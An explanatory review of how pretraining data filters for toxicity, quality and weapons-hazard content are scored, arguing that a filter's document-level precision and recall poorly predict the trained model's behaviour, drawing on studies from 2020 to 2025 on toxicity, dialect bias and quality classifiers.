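# Why a training-data filter's accuracy does not predict how the model behaves: toxicity, quality and weapons-hazard filtering

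## What a data filter is and the two ways of scoring it

The first and largest stage of building a large language model is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a very large corpus, much of it scraped from the web. Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers use, held about 250 billion pages in late 2023 and was growing by three to five billion a month, according to *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (Albalak, Elazar and colleagues, 2024). A lot of that text is useless or unwelcome, including strings of dashes, error messages, insults, pornography and a small amount of technical material that might help someone build a weapon. There is too much for people to read, so developers run automatic filters over the corpus before training starts. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes filters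 that remove duplicates, sexual content and personal data.

There are two ways to judge such a filter. The first, which takes little compute, is to run it on documents whose class is already known and count its mistakes. The second, which takes much more, is to train a model on the documents the filter lets through and then test the model. Since 2020, several research groups have run the second test and found behaviour in the trained models that the count of mistakes had not predicted.

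### Scores, thresholds and targets

Albalak and colleagues split every filter into two parts. A utility function gives each document a number, such as the estimated probability that it is a Wikipedia article. A selection mechanism then uses that number to decide whether to keep the document, usually by removing documents on the wrong side of a threshold.

Moving the threshold can change the corpus substantially even when the scorer stays the same. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) ran one classifier of biology text at two thresholds. At 0.0105, their pipeline removed about 5% of the documents meant for annealing, a short late stage of pretraining on a smaller and more selective set. At 0.5, it removed about 2%. Neither threshold is inherently correct, and developers sometimes choose one partly for the amount of text it leaves them. Some also add randomness to the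 cutoff. The quality filter for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, randomly kept some low-scoring pages so that the corpus would include some text unlike the filter's reference set.

The crudest scorer is a word blocklist. When Google researchers built C4, a web corpus for their T5 model, they dropped every page containing any word from a list originally compiled to keep a search engine's autocomplete clean. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) reports that the corpus had 395 million documents before this step and 365 million after it.

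A trained classifier is a small model that has learned from labelled examples. GPT-3's quality filter learned to tell Wikipedia, books and a curated set of web pages from raw Common Crawl, so its score measures only how closely a document resembles those reference texts. The most flexible scorer is a prompted language model, which rates each document according to written instructions. Rating a whole corpus this way is usually too expensive. In a common workaround, used in *FinerWeb-10BT* (2025), a large model labels a sample of lines and a small classifier trained on those labels scores the rest.

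These scorers can give very different results on the same text. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) reports that a word list marked 0.01% of C4 documents as toxic, while a classifier marked 5.75%. C4 had already been filtered with its own blocklist, so there was little left for a second word list to match.

Filters also differ in what they target. A toxicity filter removes text that scores as insulting, obscene, threatening or hateful. Wang, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Data Management For Training Large Language Models*, repeat a common definition of toxicity as "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable language that is likely to make someone leave a discussion". Some developers use a ready-made scorer, such as the Perspective API from Jigsaw, a Google unit. A quality filter keeps text that resembles a chosen reference set. "Quality" has no agreed meaning, as Albalak and colleagues acknowledge,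 and in practice it tends to mean prose that was written by a human and probably edited. A hazard filter is meant to keep weapons-relevant knowledge out of a model. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, built one for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons.

### Scoring the documents

The positive class is whatever content the filter is meant to remove. Running the filter on a set of labelled documents gives three counts: unwanted documents that it removed (true positives, TP), harmless documents that it removed (false positives, FP), and unwanted documents that it missed (false negatives, FN). The standard document-level metrics are calculated from these counts.

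$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP} \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN} \qquad F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Precision is the share of removed documents that belonged to the unwanted class. Recall is the share of unwanted documents that the filter caught, and the ones it missed are called leakage. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. When the two are far apart, F1 is close to the lower one, so high recall alone does not give a filter a high F1.

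Plain accuracy, the share of all documents sorted correctly, is nearly useless when the unwanted class is rare. *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) gives the example of a model that is 99% accurate and detects nothing. If one document in a thousand is hazardous, a filter that removes nothing is 99.9% accurate.

A filter's F1 also depends on which classes it covers. The classifier behind *FinerWeb-10BT* has an F1 of 0.90 on clean lines, the ones it is supposed to keep, but an average F1 of 0.66 across all classes, weighted equally.

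### Scoring the model

A model-level metric is a score for what a model trained on the filtered data knows or does. Examples include how often the model writes toxic text, how well it recognises toxic text written by others, and how many questions it answers correctly on WMDP, a public multiple-choice test whose questions serve as a proxy for weapons-relevant knowledge. This is the level developers care about. Albalak and colleagues' formal definition of data selection also uses this level: a selection method aims to maximise or minimise an objective measured on the trained model, with no reference to labelled documents.

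Developers still rely heavily on document scores because testing a filter by training models is expensive. A developer can check a rule-based filter by reading samples of what it kept and removed, or by training and evaluating a model. Albalak and colleagues call both methods slow and expensive, but training is far worse. O'Brien and colleagues put a single run of their 6.9-billion-parameter model at about 15,632 GPU hours, or five days on 128 high-end chips, and any comparison needs at least two runs, one with the filter and one without. They also noted that by mid-2025 several frontier developers had mentioned filtering their pretraining data, but none had given precise details of how they evaluated the filtering.

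Model-level scores also have faults. A model can score well above chance on the biology part of WMDP without knowing any virology. Each question has four choices, so random guessing should score 25%, but O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scored 46%.

### A worked example

Suppose a hazard filter has a recall of 98% and a false-positive rate of 5%, so it wrongly removes one harmless document in twenty. Its developer tests it on a set with equal numbers of hazardous and harmless documents, then runs it on a corpus of 400 million documents, of which 0.1% are hazardous. These numbers are invented, but the corpus is about the size of the one O'Brien and colleagues used for the main part of pretraining.

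| | Balanced test set | Corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous documents | 1,000 | 400,000 |
| Harmless documents | 1,000 | 399,600,000 |
| Hazardous, removed | 980 | 392,000 |
| Hazardous, missed | 20 | 8,000 |
| Harmless, removed | 50 | 19,980,000 |
| Recall | 98% | 98% |
| Precision | 95% | 1.9% |
| F1 | 0.97 | 0.04 |

The filter is the same in both columns. What changed is the base rate, the share of documents that are hazardous to begin with. Writing $p$ for the base rate, $r$ for recall and $f$ for the false-positive rate:

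$$\text{precision} = \frac{p\,r}{p\,r + (1-p)\,f}$$

When $p$ is tiny, harmless documents are so numerous that even a small $f$ produces far more false positives than true positives. To reach a precision of 50% on this corpus at the same recall, the developer would have to cut the false-positive rate from 5% to about 0.1%. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) traces the mistake, known as the base-rate fallacy, to a 1980 paper by Bar-Hillel. People still make it because balanced test sets are convenient to build. *MISO-BR* (2026), a corpus for detecting misogyny in Brazilian Portuguese, reports an average F1 of 0.833 on a balanced test set and calls that figure a "poor predictor of behaviour in deployment". Its best classifier has a recall of 0.822 and a false-positive rate of 0.156. In a stream where 1% of posts are misogynistic, those rates would give a precision of about 5%.

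The worked example assumes that $r$ and $f$ carry over unchanged from the test set to the corpus, but they may not. O'Brien and colleagues measured their biology blocklist on two labelled sets. Recall was 98% on both, while precision was 58% on one and 44% on the other, which also included web pages. The figures for the second set imply that the blocklist flagged roughly 69% of the harmless documents in it. The blocklist flagged only 8.42% of the whole pretraining corpus, so applying the test-set rate to the corpus would have given a figure about eight times too high. The test-set rate was higher because the harmless documents included many biology papers and web pages that the blocklist had already caught.

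The invented filter may still be worth using despite its precision of 2%. It removes about 5% of the corpus, and a developer worried about weapons might gladly accept that loss. O'Brien and colleagues chose to over-filter for this sort of reason. The same filter has an F1 of 0.04 by one calculation and 0.97 by another, and neither score is enough to decide whether to use it.

### What the corpus figures leave out

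A real developer would not have the figures in the right-hand column of the table, because nobody knows the true number of hazardous documents in a web corpus. Leaks are also hard to find by reading samples. In the example, the filter kept about 380 million documents, of which 8,000 were leaks, or about one in 47,000. A reviewer who read 10,000 of the kept documents at random would have roughly a one-in-five chance of finding even one leak. Developers therefore nearly always estimate recall on the corpus by extrapolating from a test set.

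Even if we were certain that the filter missed 8,000 hazardous documents, we would not know which ones. They might be a random 2% of the hazardous material, or they might all be of one type that the filter fails to detect. The expert-labelled documents that O'Brien and colleagues had were almost all scientific papers. They worried that the same knowledge could appear in lecture transcripts, news articles or exam questions, so they had a language model rewrite papers in those forms to broaden the training and test data. A filter that misses every lecture transcript and a filter whose misses are scattered across document types can both have 98% recall on a test set made of papers.

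The table counts a laboratory manual and a news item that get past the filter as one miss each, regardless of what they teach the model. It also ignores repetition. If 200 documents in the corpus contain the same fact and the filter misses 2% of them at random, four copies remain. Whether a model can learn the fact from four copies depends on the model and the training run, so it can't be determined from labelled documents alone.

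The 20 million harmless removals raise a similar difficulty, because false positives are concentrated in text that resembles the target. Losing a random 5% of a web corpus instead would probably do little damage, since a developer could replace it with other web text. Dodge and colleagues sampled 100,000 of the documents that C4's blocklist had removed, and only 31% fell into largely sexual clusters. Other clusters dealt with medicine, science, law and politics. The blocklist also removed 42% of the documents that a dialect model classed as African American English and 32% of those it classed as Hispanic-aligned English, against 6.2% for White-aligned English. A biology filter can make similar mistakes, since the blocklist of O'Brien and colleagues includes "inactivated vaccine", "in situ hybridisation" and "bioinformatics", all everyday terms in legitimate work. How much a model loses from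 these removals depends on how much similar text remains in the corpus.

To test directly whether document scores are a good guide to the resulting model, researchers would build several filters of differing accuracy, train an otherwise identical model on each filter's output, and check whether the filters and the models rank in the same order. They often stop short of this because of the costs already described. *DETER* (2026), which proposes a method for suppressing medical knowledge during pretraining, says that both missed documents and wrongly removed ones could cause problems, but it does not vary the quality of its classifier. The experiments from 2020 onwards approximate this comparison in different ways, and they all bear on when a better document score means a better model.

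## 2020 to 2022: first tests of toxicity and quality filters

A language model trained on insults learns to produce them. Researchers who trained models on filtered text found that filtering reduced toxicity, but that strict filters also did unintended damage. It had seemed that removing bad text would remove bad behaviour, and that a stricter filter would do more good than a lenient one. Gao (2021) called the second assumption "conventional wisdom" in *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data*.

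### Toxic text from harmless prompts

*RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan et al., 2020) introduced the test that much of this work relied on. Gehman and colleagues took 100,000 sentences from OpenWebText, an open imitation of the corpus used to train OpenAI's GPT-2, with 25,000 from each quarter of the Perspective API's range of toxicity scores. They split each sentence in two, gave the first half to a model as a prompt, and had the model generate 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens each, which they scored with Perspective. Their "probability of toxicity" is the share of prompts with at least one continuation scoring 0.5 or more.

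RealToxicityPrompts tested GPT-1, GPT-2, GPT-3 and CTRL, a model that takes a control token for the kind of text it should write. On prompts that Perspective rated as non-toxic, the probability that at least one of 25 continuations was toxic ranged from 0.44 to 0.60. This measure is demanding, since a model would score 0.48, as GPT-2 did, if only about 2.6% of its continuations were toxic and every prompt carried the same risk. For 327 prompts, every model wrote at least one continuation scoring 0.9 or more, including the versions of GPT-2 that the researchers had tried to detoxify. Many of these prompts were toxic themselves, but others just ended with an opening quotation mark or a phrase like "full of".

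CTRL with its Wikipedia token wrote much less toxic text than the other models when it had no prompt, but scored 0.44 on non-toxic prompts, close to the rest. Gehman and colleagues took this to mean that a prompt can make even a model trained only on Wikipedia write toxic text. But they describe this as the same CTRL model they used to generate web text, so the result is weak evidence of how a model trained only on clean data would behave.

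Their better evidence came from training GPT-2 further on non-toxic documents, which cut the probability of toxicity from 0.48 to 0.23 on non-toxic prompts and from 0.88 to 0.59 on toxic ones. Further training on toxic documents raised both figures. The training data clearly affected toxicity, but GPT-2 had already been trained on plenty of toxic text, and Gehman and colleagues wondered whether a model could ever fully forget it. The next step was to filter the corpus before pretraining.

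### Filtering before pretraining

In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) at DeepMind trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on C4. They then trained the same design on three filtered versions of C4, which excluded documents with Perspective scores above 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05 respectively. The table shows each model's probability of toxicity and its accuracy on LAMBADA, a test of predicting words that depend on distant context.

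| Filter threshold | Share of C4 kept | No prompt | Non-toxic prompts | Toxic prompts | LAMBADA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0.16 | 0.44 | 0.87 | 50.1% |
| 0.2 | 85% | 0.09 | 0.28 | 0.63 | 48.5% |
| 0.1 | 57% | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.56 | 43.9% |
| 0.05 | 22% | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.41 | 34.9% |

Every filtered model was less toxic than the unfiltered one on every measure. But most of the improvement on non-toxic prompts came from removing the first 15% of the corpus. Removing another 63% lowered the toxicity figure for those prompts from 0.28 to 0.17. Without a prompt, the model filtered at a threshold of 0.1 was slightly more toxic than the one filtered at 0.2. The same reversal appeared in longer continuations, though it could still be a quirk of one training run.

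The strictest filter was a very poor document classifier, and a developer choosing by precision would have rejected it, but it produced the least toxic model. Perspective's scores are calibrated, so a score of 0.1 is supposed to mean a 10% chance that the text is toxic. Only 0.6% of C4 documents scored 0.5 or more. Lowering the threshold from 0.1 to 0.05 removed another 131 million documents, and if the calibration holds for web pages, at least nine in ten of them were harmless. The lower threshold made the filter less precise, but the probability of toxicity on toxic prompts fell from 0.56 to 0.41.

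That model was also the least capable. Its loss, the average penalty per token for predicting text badly, was about the same as that of an unfiltered model with 417 million parameters, less than a third of its size. On LAMBADA it did worse than the smaller model, which scored 41.9%. Welbl and colleagues saw no sign of overfitting on the smaller corpora, so the damage probably came more from the kind of text the filter removed than from the amount. Loss rose by 7% on the documents least likely to be toxic and by 34% on the most likely. The model also became slightly worse at recognising toxicity. A toxicity classifier trained on its internal representations had an F1 of 0.73, compared with 0.78 for the unfiltered model. Longpre and colleagues examined this trade-off more directly in a controlled comparison in 2023.

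Welbl and colleagues lowered the toxicity score more by filtering the model's output than by filtering its training data. They had a model trained on unfiltered data generate up to four continuations and used a separate classifier to pick an acceptable one. On non-toxic prompts, the probability of toxicity was 0.05 with this method, compared with 0.17 when they instead discarded 78% of the training data. Combining the two methods lowered it to 0.01.

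### Where human raters disagreed

All of these toxicity figures depend on Perspective, which Jigsaw trained on online comments and which may be less reliable on other text. Gehman and colleagues had already compared its scores with their own judgements and found a correlation of 0.83 on 100 human-written documents, but only 0.65 on 100 passages written by GPT-2.

Welbl and colleagues therefore asked people to rate 300 continuations from each setup, with at least three raters per continuation. High-scoring outputs had become rare, so they included a larger share of them and corrected for this in the averages. The average human rating fell roughly in step with the average Perspective score, so the filtered models really were less toxic.

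However, among the outputs that Perspective scored above 0.75, the raters found far fewer toxic ones than the scores implied, and the gap grew as the detoxification got stronger. After the strongest measures, most of these outputs were false positives. The paper's examples include descriptions of beer and an advertisement for double bass lessons. Several contain words such as "spiciness" and "spiccato", which begin with the letters of an ethnic slur, and this may have caused the high scores.

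Identity terms caused a similar problem. Among outputs that scored above 0.5 for toxicity, the word "gay" appeared in 4.1% of the unfiltered model's and 30.2% of the most strictly filtered model's. One of the researchers read 50 such outputs and judged about a third to be false positives, another third to be toxic, and the rest to be unclear.

This is partly the base-rate effect from the worked example, applied to outputs instead of training documents. Once toxic outputs are rare, a developer who keeps lowering the score may mostly be training the model to avoid harmless text that the classifier flags, such as beer reviews and sentences containing the word "gay". Welbl and colleagues said it was unclear whether lowering the automatic score further would make the text any less toxic to human readers.

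### When the same classifier filters and scores

Welbl and colleagues used Perspective both to filter the training data and to score the resulting models. They chose it as the filter because it most closely matched the automatic evaluation, but this choice makes the evaluation partly circular.

Suppose a share $p$ of a model's outputs is toxic, and the classifier flags a share $r$ of the toxic outputs and a share $f$ of the harmless ones. The measured toxicity is

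$$\text{measured toxicity} = p\,r + (1-p)\,f$$

The developer wants $p$, the share of the model's output that is toxic, to fall. But a training filter built on the same classifier that measures toxicity can also lower $r$, the share of toxic output that the classifier flags, and $f$, the share of harmless output that it wrongly flags. The filter leaves in toxic text that the classifier misses, so any toxic text the model still writes will tend to be of that kind, and $r$ falls. It also removes harmless text that the classifier wrongly flags, so the model writes less of it and $f$ falls. For example, with invented numbers, if $p$ stays at 4% while $r$ drops from 80% to 50% and $f$ from 2% to 1%, measured toxicity falls by 42% even though the model is as toxic as before.

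This could explain why, in the human study, the rank correlation between Perspective's scores and the human ratings fell from 0.49 for the unfiltered model to 0.30 for the model trained with the strictest filter. The correlation for the separate classifier, which was not used to filter the training data, fell only from 0.59 to 0.54. But when the researchers used that classifier to filter outputs instead, its correlation was 0.62 and Perspective's dropped to 0.35, the opposite of what we would expect from circularity. With 300 outputs per setup, it is hard to say how much of the drop in measured toxicity was an artefact.

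The human ratings are the best check available, though they were not completely independent of Perspective. The researchers selected outputs partly by Perspective score and adapted their instructions to raters from those used for Perspective's training data. Many later evaluations had no human ratings. For example, *GLaM* (2021), which describes a large Google model, reused the same prompts and classifier, and used Perspective's probabilities to estimate how many human reviewers would find the text toxic.

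### Whose text the filters removed

If a classifier makes more mistakes on some people's writing, a filter built on it will remove more of that writing. In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) traced the problem to the labelled data used to train toxicity classifiers. Annotators who don't know African American English often mistake it for abuse. A lot of real abuse also mentions minority groups, so a classifier can learn to treat any mention of them as a sign of toxicity.

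C4's blocklist had a similar effect without any classifier. Dodge and colleagues also found that it was more likely to remove documents that mentioned sexual orientation than documents that mentioned race or ethnicity. When they read a sample of the removed documents, 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual. In the finished corpus, their dialect model classed 97.8% of documents as White-aligned English and 0.07% as African American English. They recommended against using blocklists on web corpora and predicted that models trained on the filtered text would do poorly on text by and about minorities, but they didn't train models to test this.

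Xu and colleagues measured how detoxification after pretraining, rather than a pretraining filter, affects models. They applied several methods to GPT-2, including further training on non-toxic comments and steering the model away from toxicity during text generation. They then compared the model's perplexity, which is higher the worse a model predicts a text, on non-toxic tweets in White-aligned English and their equivalents in African American English. Because the tweets were matched for meaning, a difference in topic can't explain the results.

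The original GPT-2 had about three times the perplexity on the African American English versions. The ratio rose to almost 400 as the researchers strengthened one steering method. Another method multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on the White-aligned tweets and by 4.3 on tweets that mentioned minority identities. Crowdworkers also rated the detoxified models' continuations as less fluent and less relevant when the prompt was in African American English.

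Welbl and colleagues found the same pattern with a pretraining filter. Their unfiltered model predicted Wikipedia sentences about male and female actors almost equally well, but the filtered models did worse on the sentences about women. Filtering raised loss on text about every ethnic group they tested, and most on text about Hispanic Americans, which the unfiltered model had predicted best. It also raised loss more on tweets in African American English than on those in White-aligned English.

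The automatic toxicity score again matched human ratings poorly. When prompted with tweets, the most strictly filtered model had a probability of toxicity of 0.22 for African American English and 0.14 for White-aligned English. Human raters gave the two sets of continuations average toxicity scores of 0.02 and 0.04, a difference within the margin of error.

Loss can hide harm as well. Welbl and colleagues showed this for a filter on a model's outputs that accepts each text $x$ with probability $c(x)$, which is never lower than some minimum $\epsilon$. If the original model writes $x$ with probability $p(x)$, the filtered one writes it with probability $p(x)\,c(x)/Z$, where $Z$ is the overall acceptance rate. Since $Z$ is at most 1, this is at least $\epsilon\,p(x)$. For a document of $n$ tokens, that gives

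$$\text{loss after filtering} \le \text{loss before filtering} + \frac{-\ln \epsilon}{n}$$

If the filter accepts only one in 100 million texts about women, the model would almost never write about women, yet the loss on a 1,000-token document about a woman rises by at most 0.018 per token. Welbl and colleagues argued that for training filters too, a large increase in loss for one group is evidence of harm, but a small increase doesn't show that the filter is safe.

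### What a quality classifier measures

Quality filters raise a more basic problem because it is unclear what counts as a correct classification. Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, rebuilt GPT-3's quality filter from OpenAI's published description. Their version distinguished its reference texts from raw Common Crawl with an F1 of 90.4%, which is good by the usual document-level standard.

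They ran it on 910,000 articles from the newspapers of 1,410 American high schools. Among opinion pieces, those about Trump and the presidential election scored 35 percentage points higher than those about food, and using "I" or "you" lowered the score by about 5 points. Newspapers from larger schools in richer, more educated and more urban areas scored higher on average. Each of these social effects was small. For example, a doubling of local home values was associated with an increase of about one point. All the school and area characteristics together explained only 14% of the variation between schools.

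The classifier's F1 of 90.4% was no evidence that it recognised good writing in general, as its scores bore little relation to other measures of quality. Articles from reliable and unreliable news outlets had almost the same distribution of scores. On essays from an English proficiency exam, the scores had a correlation of only 0.12 with the examiners' marks, and they depended much more on the exam question than on how well the candidate had answered it. Pulitzer-winning poetry and plays tended to score lower than fan fiction.

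### How strict a quality filter should be

Gururangan and colleagues didn't train language models on the filtered text. Gao, at the open research group EleutherAI, had already done so with a similar filter. He used fastText, a small and fast type of text classifier, to separate OpenWebText2 from raw Common Crawl, and copied GPT-3's randomised cutoff. For each document the filter draws a random number $\tau$ from a Pareto distribution, which mostly gives small values and occasionally large ones, and keeps the document if

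$$\tau > 1 - \text{score}$$

A parameter $\alpha$ sets the filter's strictness. In the form of the distribution that starts at zero, a document with score $s$ passes the filter with probability $(2-s)^{-\alpha}$. For a document with the lowest possible score, that probability is 50% at $\alpha = 1$ and about one in 256 at $\alpha = 8$.

Gao tested six settings, which discarded between 41% and 93% of the documents. GPT-3's developers had discarded about 98.7%. At each setting he kept filtering until he had 40 GB of text, then trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on that text and gave the model 13 standard tests, such as answering science questions and choosing plausible endings. Because every corpus was the same size, a strict filter couldn't do worse just by leaving the model less text.

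Average accuracy rose at first and then fell as the filter became stricter. Some of the tests showed no clear trend, because scores stayed near chance or varied too much. Most of the others also rose and then fell, each peaking at a different strictness. The most heavily filtered corpus produced the best model on almost none of them. The classifier was the same throughout, so its accuracy on labelled documents could not have predicted the strictness at which each test peaked.

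Gao attributed this to Goodhart's law, the tendency of a statistical relationship to break down once people use it for control. The classifier's score is a useful proxy for quality as long as better documents usually score higher. Its errors matter more when the filter keeps only the highest-scoring documents. Such a filter selects for quality, but also for documents that the classifier overrates because they superficially resemble the reference text.

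This version of Goodhart's law explains why the benefits of stricter filtering would shrink, but it doesn't as easily explain why the model's accuracy would fall. If the classifier's errors were random and normally distributed, the highest-scoring documents would still be the best on average, and stricter filtering would keep helping a little. The model probably gets worse only if the filter removes something useful from the training data.

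A second experiment supports that explanation. Gao trained another classifier to distinguish a collection of books from OpenWebText and used it to measure how much book-like text each filtered corpus contained. The share stayed roughly level until the quality filter was discarding about 60% of documents, then dropped sharply. If the filter were selecting for good writing, the share should have risen with strictness, since junk web pages look nothing like books. Text resembling medical abstracts began to disappear even earlier. In both cases the drop came before accuracy fell on a related test. This fits the idea that the missing text caused the decline, although Gao didn't put the text back to check.

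Gao expected the best settings to differ for other tests, classifiers and corpora. Later work has supported the use of quality classifiers without showing that stricter filtering is always better. *DataComp-LM* (2024) compared several kinds of model-based quality filter and got the best results from a fastText classifier, the type Gao had used.

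## 2023: a controlled comparison of toxicity and quality filters

In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) tested toxicity filters and quality filters with the same procedure. Welbl and colleagues' earlier results on toxicity filters and Gao's on a quality filter can't be used to compare the two kinds, because they came from different corpora and different tests. Longpre, Yauney and colleagues trained 28 models of 1.5 billion parameters from scratch on differently prepared corpora. Toxicity filters made the models less toxic, but also worse at answering questions and recognising toxic text. Quality filters mostly improved both abilities, but seemed to make the models more toxic.

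The researchers said they ran each experiment only once, without the repeats common in cheaper research, so a difference of one or two per cent between two models could be chance. Effects that kept growing as the filter became stricter are more reliable.

### The filters and the tests

Longpre and colleagues trained the models on C4 or the Pile, a collection of 22 sources that includes web pages, books, biomedical papers, computer code and court filings. They removed near-duplicates from both datasets. They used a version of C4 that had not been through the blocklist, so it contained more toxic text to filter.

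To filter for toxicity, they removed everything that scored above a threshold on the Perspective API. They tried thresholds of 0.95, 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, from least to most strict, on each corpus. Perspective's documentation recommends thresholds from 0.3 to 0.9, depending on the purpose. They also tested the original C4 blocklist as a separate filter.

For quality, Longpre and colleagues used the classifier Google had built for its large models GLaM and PaLM. This simple linear model uses the words in a document, ignoring their order, to estimate how closely the document resembles Wikipedia, books and a few selected websites. Scores run from 0 for the highest quality to 1 for the lowest. The researchers removed C4 documents scoring above 0.975, 0.95, 0.9 or 0.7, so here too a lower threshold is stricter.

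Each classifier was also used as an inverse filter. One inverse filter removed the least toxic text, with Perspective scores below 0.06. The other removed the highest-quality text, with scores below 0.5 on a scale where lower means better quality. The remaining models were used to test the effects of the corpus's age and of dropping whole sources from the Pile.

Each model then took three kinds of test:

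- **Question answering.** The researchers finetuned the model, which means training it further on examples of a task, using a popular set of questions called Natural Questions. They then tested it on 27 question sets, including Natural Questions itself, grouped mostly by where the questions came from.
- **Toxicity identification.** They finetuned the model separately on three labelled datasets and measured how well it recognised toxic examples in each. The score is the probability that the model ranks a random toxic example above a random harmless one, so guessing would give 50%.
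- **Toxic generation.** With no finetuning, the model continued prompts from RealToxicityPrompts and a set of prompts mentioning gender, race or religion. Perspective scored the continuations, again with 0.5 as the cutoff.

The changes below are percentages relative to a model trained on the unfiltered version of the same corpus.

### Less toxic, and worse at recognising toxicity

| Perspective filter on C4 | Share of data kept | Toxic generation | Toxicity identification | Question answering |
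|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse (removes scores below 0.06) | 92% | +15.6% | +1.4% | +1.7% |
| None | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 98% | 0.0% | −0.7% | +0.2% |
| 0.9 | 95% | −9.0% | −0.9% | −0.7% |
| 0.7 | 86% | −23.8% | −1.6% | −1.2% |
| 0.5 | 76% | −35.0% | −1.8% | −2.0% |
| 0.3 | 61% | −52.1% | −5.2% | −2.7% |

On non-toxic prompts, the probability of toxic output fell from 42% for the model trained on unfiltered data to 20% for the one trained on the most strictly filtered data. The pattern was the same on the Pile, but the changes were smaller. The strictest filter there reduced toxic generation by 31.1% and toxicity identification by 2.7%.

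Most of the losses in identification are small and should be interpreted cautiously. The paper's appendix gives two sets of scores for unfiltered C4, and they differ by as much as 1.9 points on a single dataset, so a drop of 0.7% in one model means little. But on both corpora, identification got worse at every step from the mildest filter to the strictest, and that ordering doesn't depend on which baseline we use. The pattern is also consistent with Welbl and colleagues' finding that their strictest filter made their model's internal representations slightly less useful for detecting toxicity.

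The loss at the strictest setting was clearly more than noise, and it varied widely between test sets. On the harder of two test sets from DynaHate, a collection of hate speech, the score fell from 84.2 to 75.6. On Toxigen, which covers subtle and implied toxicity towards minorities, it fell only from 91.1 to 90.2. Perhaps Perspective catches open hatred more reliably than implied stereotypes, so the filter removed more of the text that would teach a model to recognise DynaHate's examples. Longpre and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

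As a classifier of toxic documents, the inverse filter has precision and recall close to zero, because it removes only text that Perspective scores as almost certainly harmless. Yet among the models in the toxicity experiments, the one trained on its output was the best at identifying toxicity on all four test sets and the best on average at question answering. It was also the most toxic, so the filter would suit a developer who wants a model for content moderation but not one who wants a model for writing.

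Longpre and colleagues recommended inverse filters to developers who want to detect toxicity, but their evidence for this is weaker than their evidence for the drop in toxic generation. On one dataset, Social Bias Frames, the model trained with the inverse toxicity filter scored 93.2. The unfiltered model scored 91.2 in the same set of results but 93.1 in the other set. Across all four test sets, the model trained with the strictest quality filter averaged 90.3, compared with 90.1 for the inverse toxicity filter, so a developer might identify toxicity just as well by removing low-quality text.

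They also argued that during pretraining, developers should prioritize the model's ability to identify toxic text over reducing toxic generation, since later training and output controls can reduce toxic generation. Researchers tested a version of that argument in 2025 by studying how toxic pretraining data affects later safety training.

### Was it only the loss of data?

Stricter toxicity filters leave less text, and Longpre and colleagues acknowledged that this alone might explain the worse question answering. The quality experiments make that unlikely. Three of the C4 models learned from almost the same amount of data:

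| Filter | Share of C4 kept | Question answering |
|---|---|---|
| Quality, threshold 0.9 | 73% | +1.2% |
| Toxicity, threshold 0.5 | 76% | −2.0% |
| Inverse quality, threshold 0.5 | 73% | −3.1% |

The strictest quality filter discarded more than half of C4, but the model trained on the rest still did slightly better than the one trained on unfiltered C4, so the kind of text removed evidently mattered more than the amount.

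The models with smaller corpora trained for as long as the others. The paper lists one training schedule for all the 1.5-billion-parameter models: 88,064 steps, each with 4,096 sequences of 512 tokens, or about 185 billion tokens in total. A model with 61% of C4 therefore went over its text about 1.6 times as often as a model with all of it. Repetition on that scale seems to do little harm. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), an 8.7-billion-parameter model that made four passes over 44 billion tokens finished with a validation loss only 0.5% higher than a model that made one pass over 178 billion. That training run was about as long as those of the C4 models, with a much larger cut in unique text. Validation loss does not measure question answering directly, but given this comparison, repetition is unlikely to explain most of the decline.

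A more likely cause is that the text Perspective scores as toxic includes a lot of good text. Longpre and colleagues found that high-toxicity documents in C4 were 2.5 times as long as the average document. High-toxicity documents also had higher quality scores than low-toxicity ones. Books help to explain this because they contain well-edited sentences as well as strong language and sex. When the researchers removed the books from the Pile, which made up 7% of the data, question-answering performance fell by 2.7%. When they removed the academic papers, which made up 13%, it rose by 0.2%.

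So a filter with excellent precision could still hurt a model's general ability. If it removes a novel full of abuse, it has classified the novel correctly, but the model then can't learn from the rest of the novel.

### Who gained from the quality filter

The quality filter's effects varied much more between kinds of question. The average in the table below also includes common-sense questions and contrast sets, which are existing questions that people edited to make them harder.

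| Quality filter on C4 | Share kept | Wikipedia | Web | Books | Biomedical | Academic | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse (removes scores below 0.5) | 73% | −5.0% | −4.5% | +2.1% | −2.2% | −2.7% | −3.1% |
| 0.975 | 91% | +1.2% | +0.7% | −2.2% | +6.1% | +6.4% | +2.5% |
| 0.95 | 84% | −1.2% | +1.0% | −4.0% | +3.7% | −0.3% | +1.0% |
| 0.9 | 73% | −0.3% | +0.8% | −3.5% | +1.8% | +1.0% | +1.2% |
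| 0.7 | 46% | −1.2% | +0.8% | −6.7% | +1.7% | +0.8% | +0.7% |

The mildest filter gave the best average, so most of the benefit came from removing the worst 9% of the text. Gao had also found that a quality filter stops helping if it is too strict.

The quality classifier's scores were a poor guide to which questions the filter would help a model answer. When Longpre and colleagues ran the classifier on the Pile, Wikipedia and books scored highest, while biomedical papers, other academic papers and code scored low. They worried that a filter built on such a classifier might remove a lot of useful specialised text from the web. Yet the mildest filter helped most with biomedical and academic questions, apart from a similar gain on contrast sets, and every version of the filter hurt performance on questions about books.

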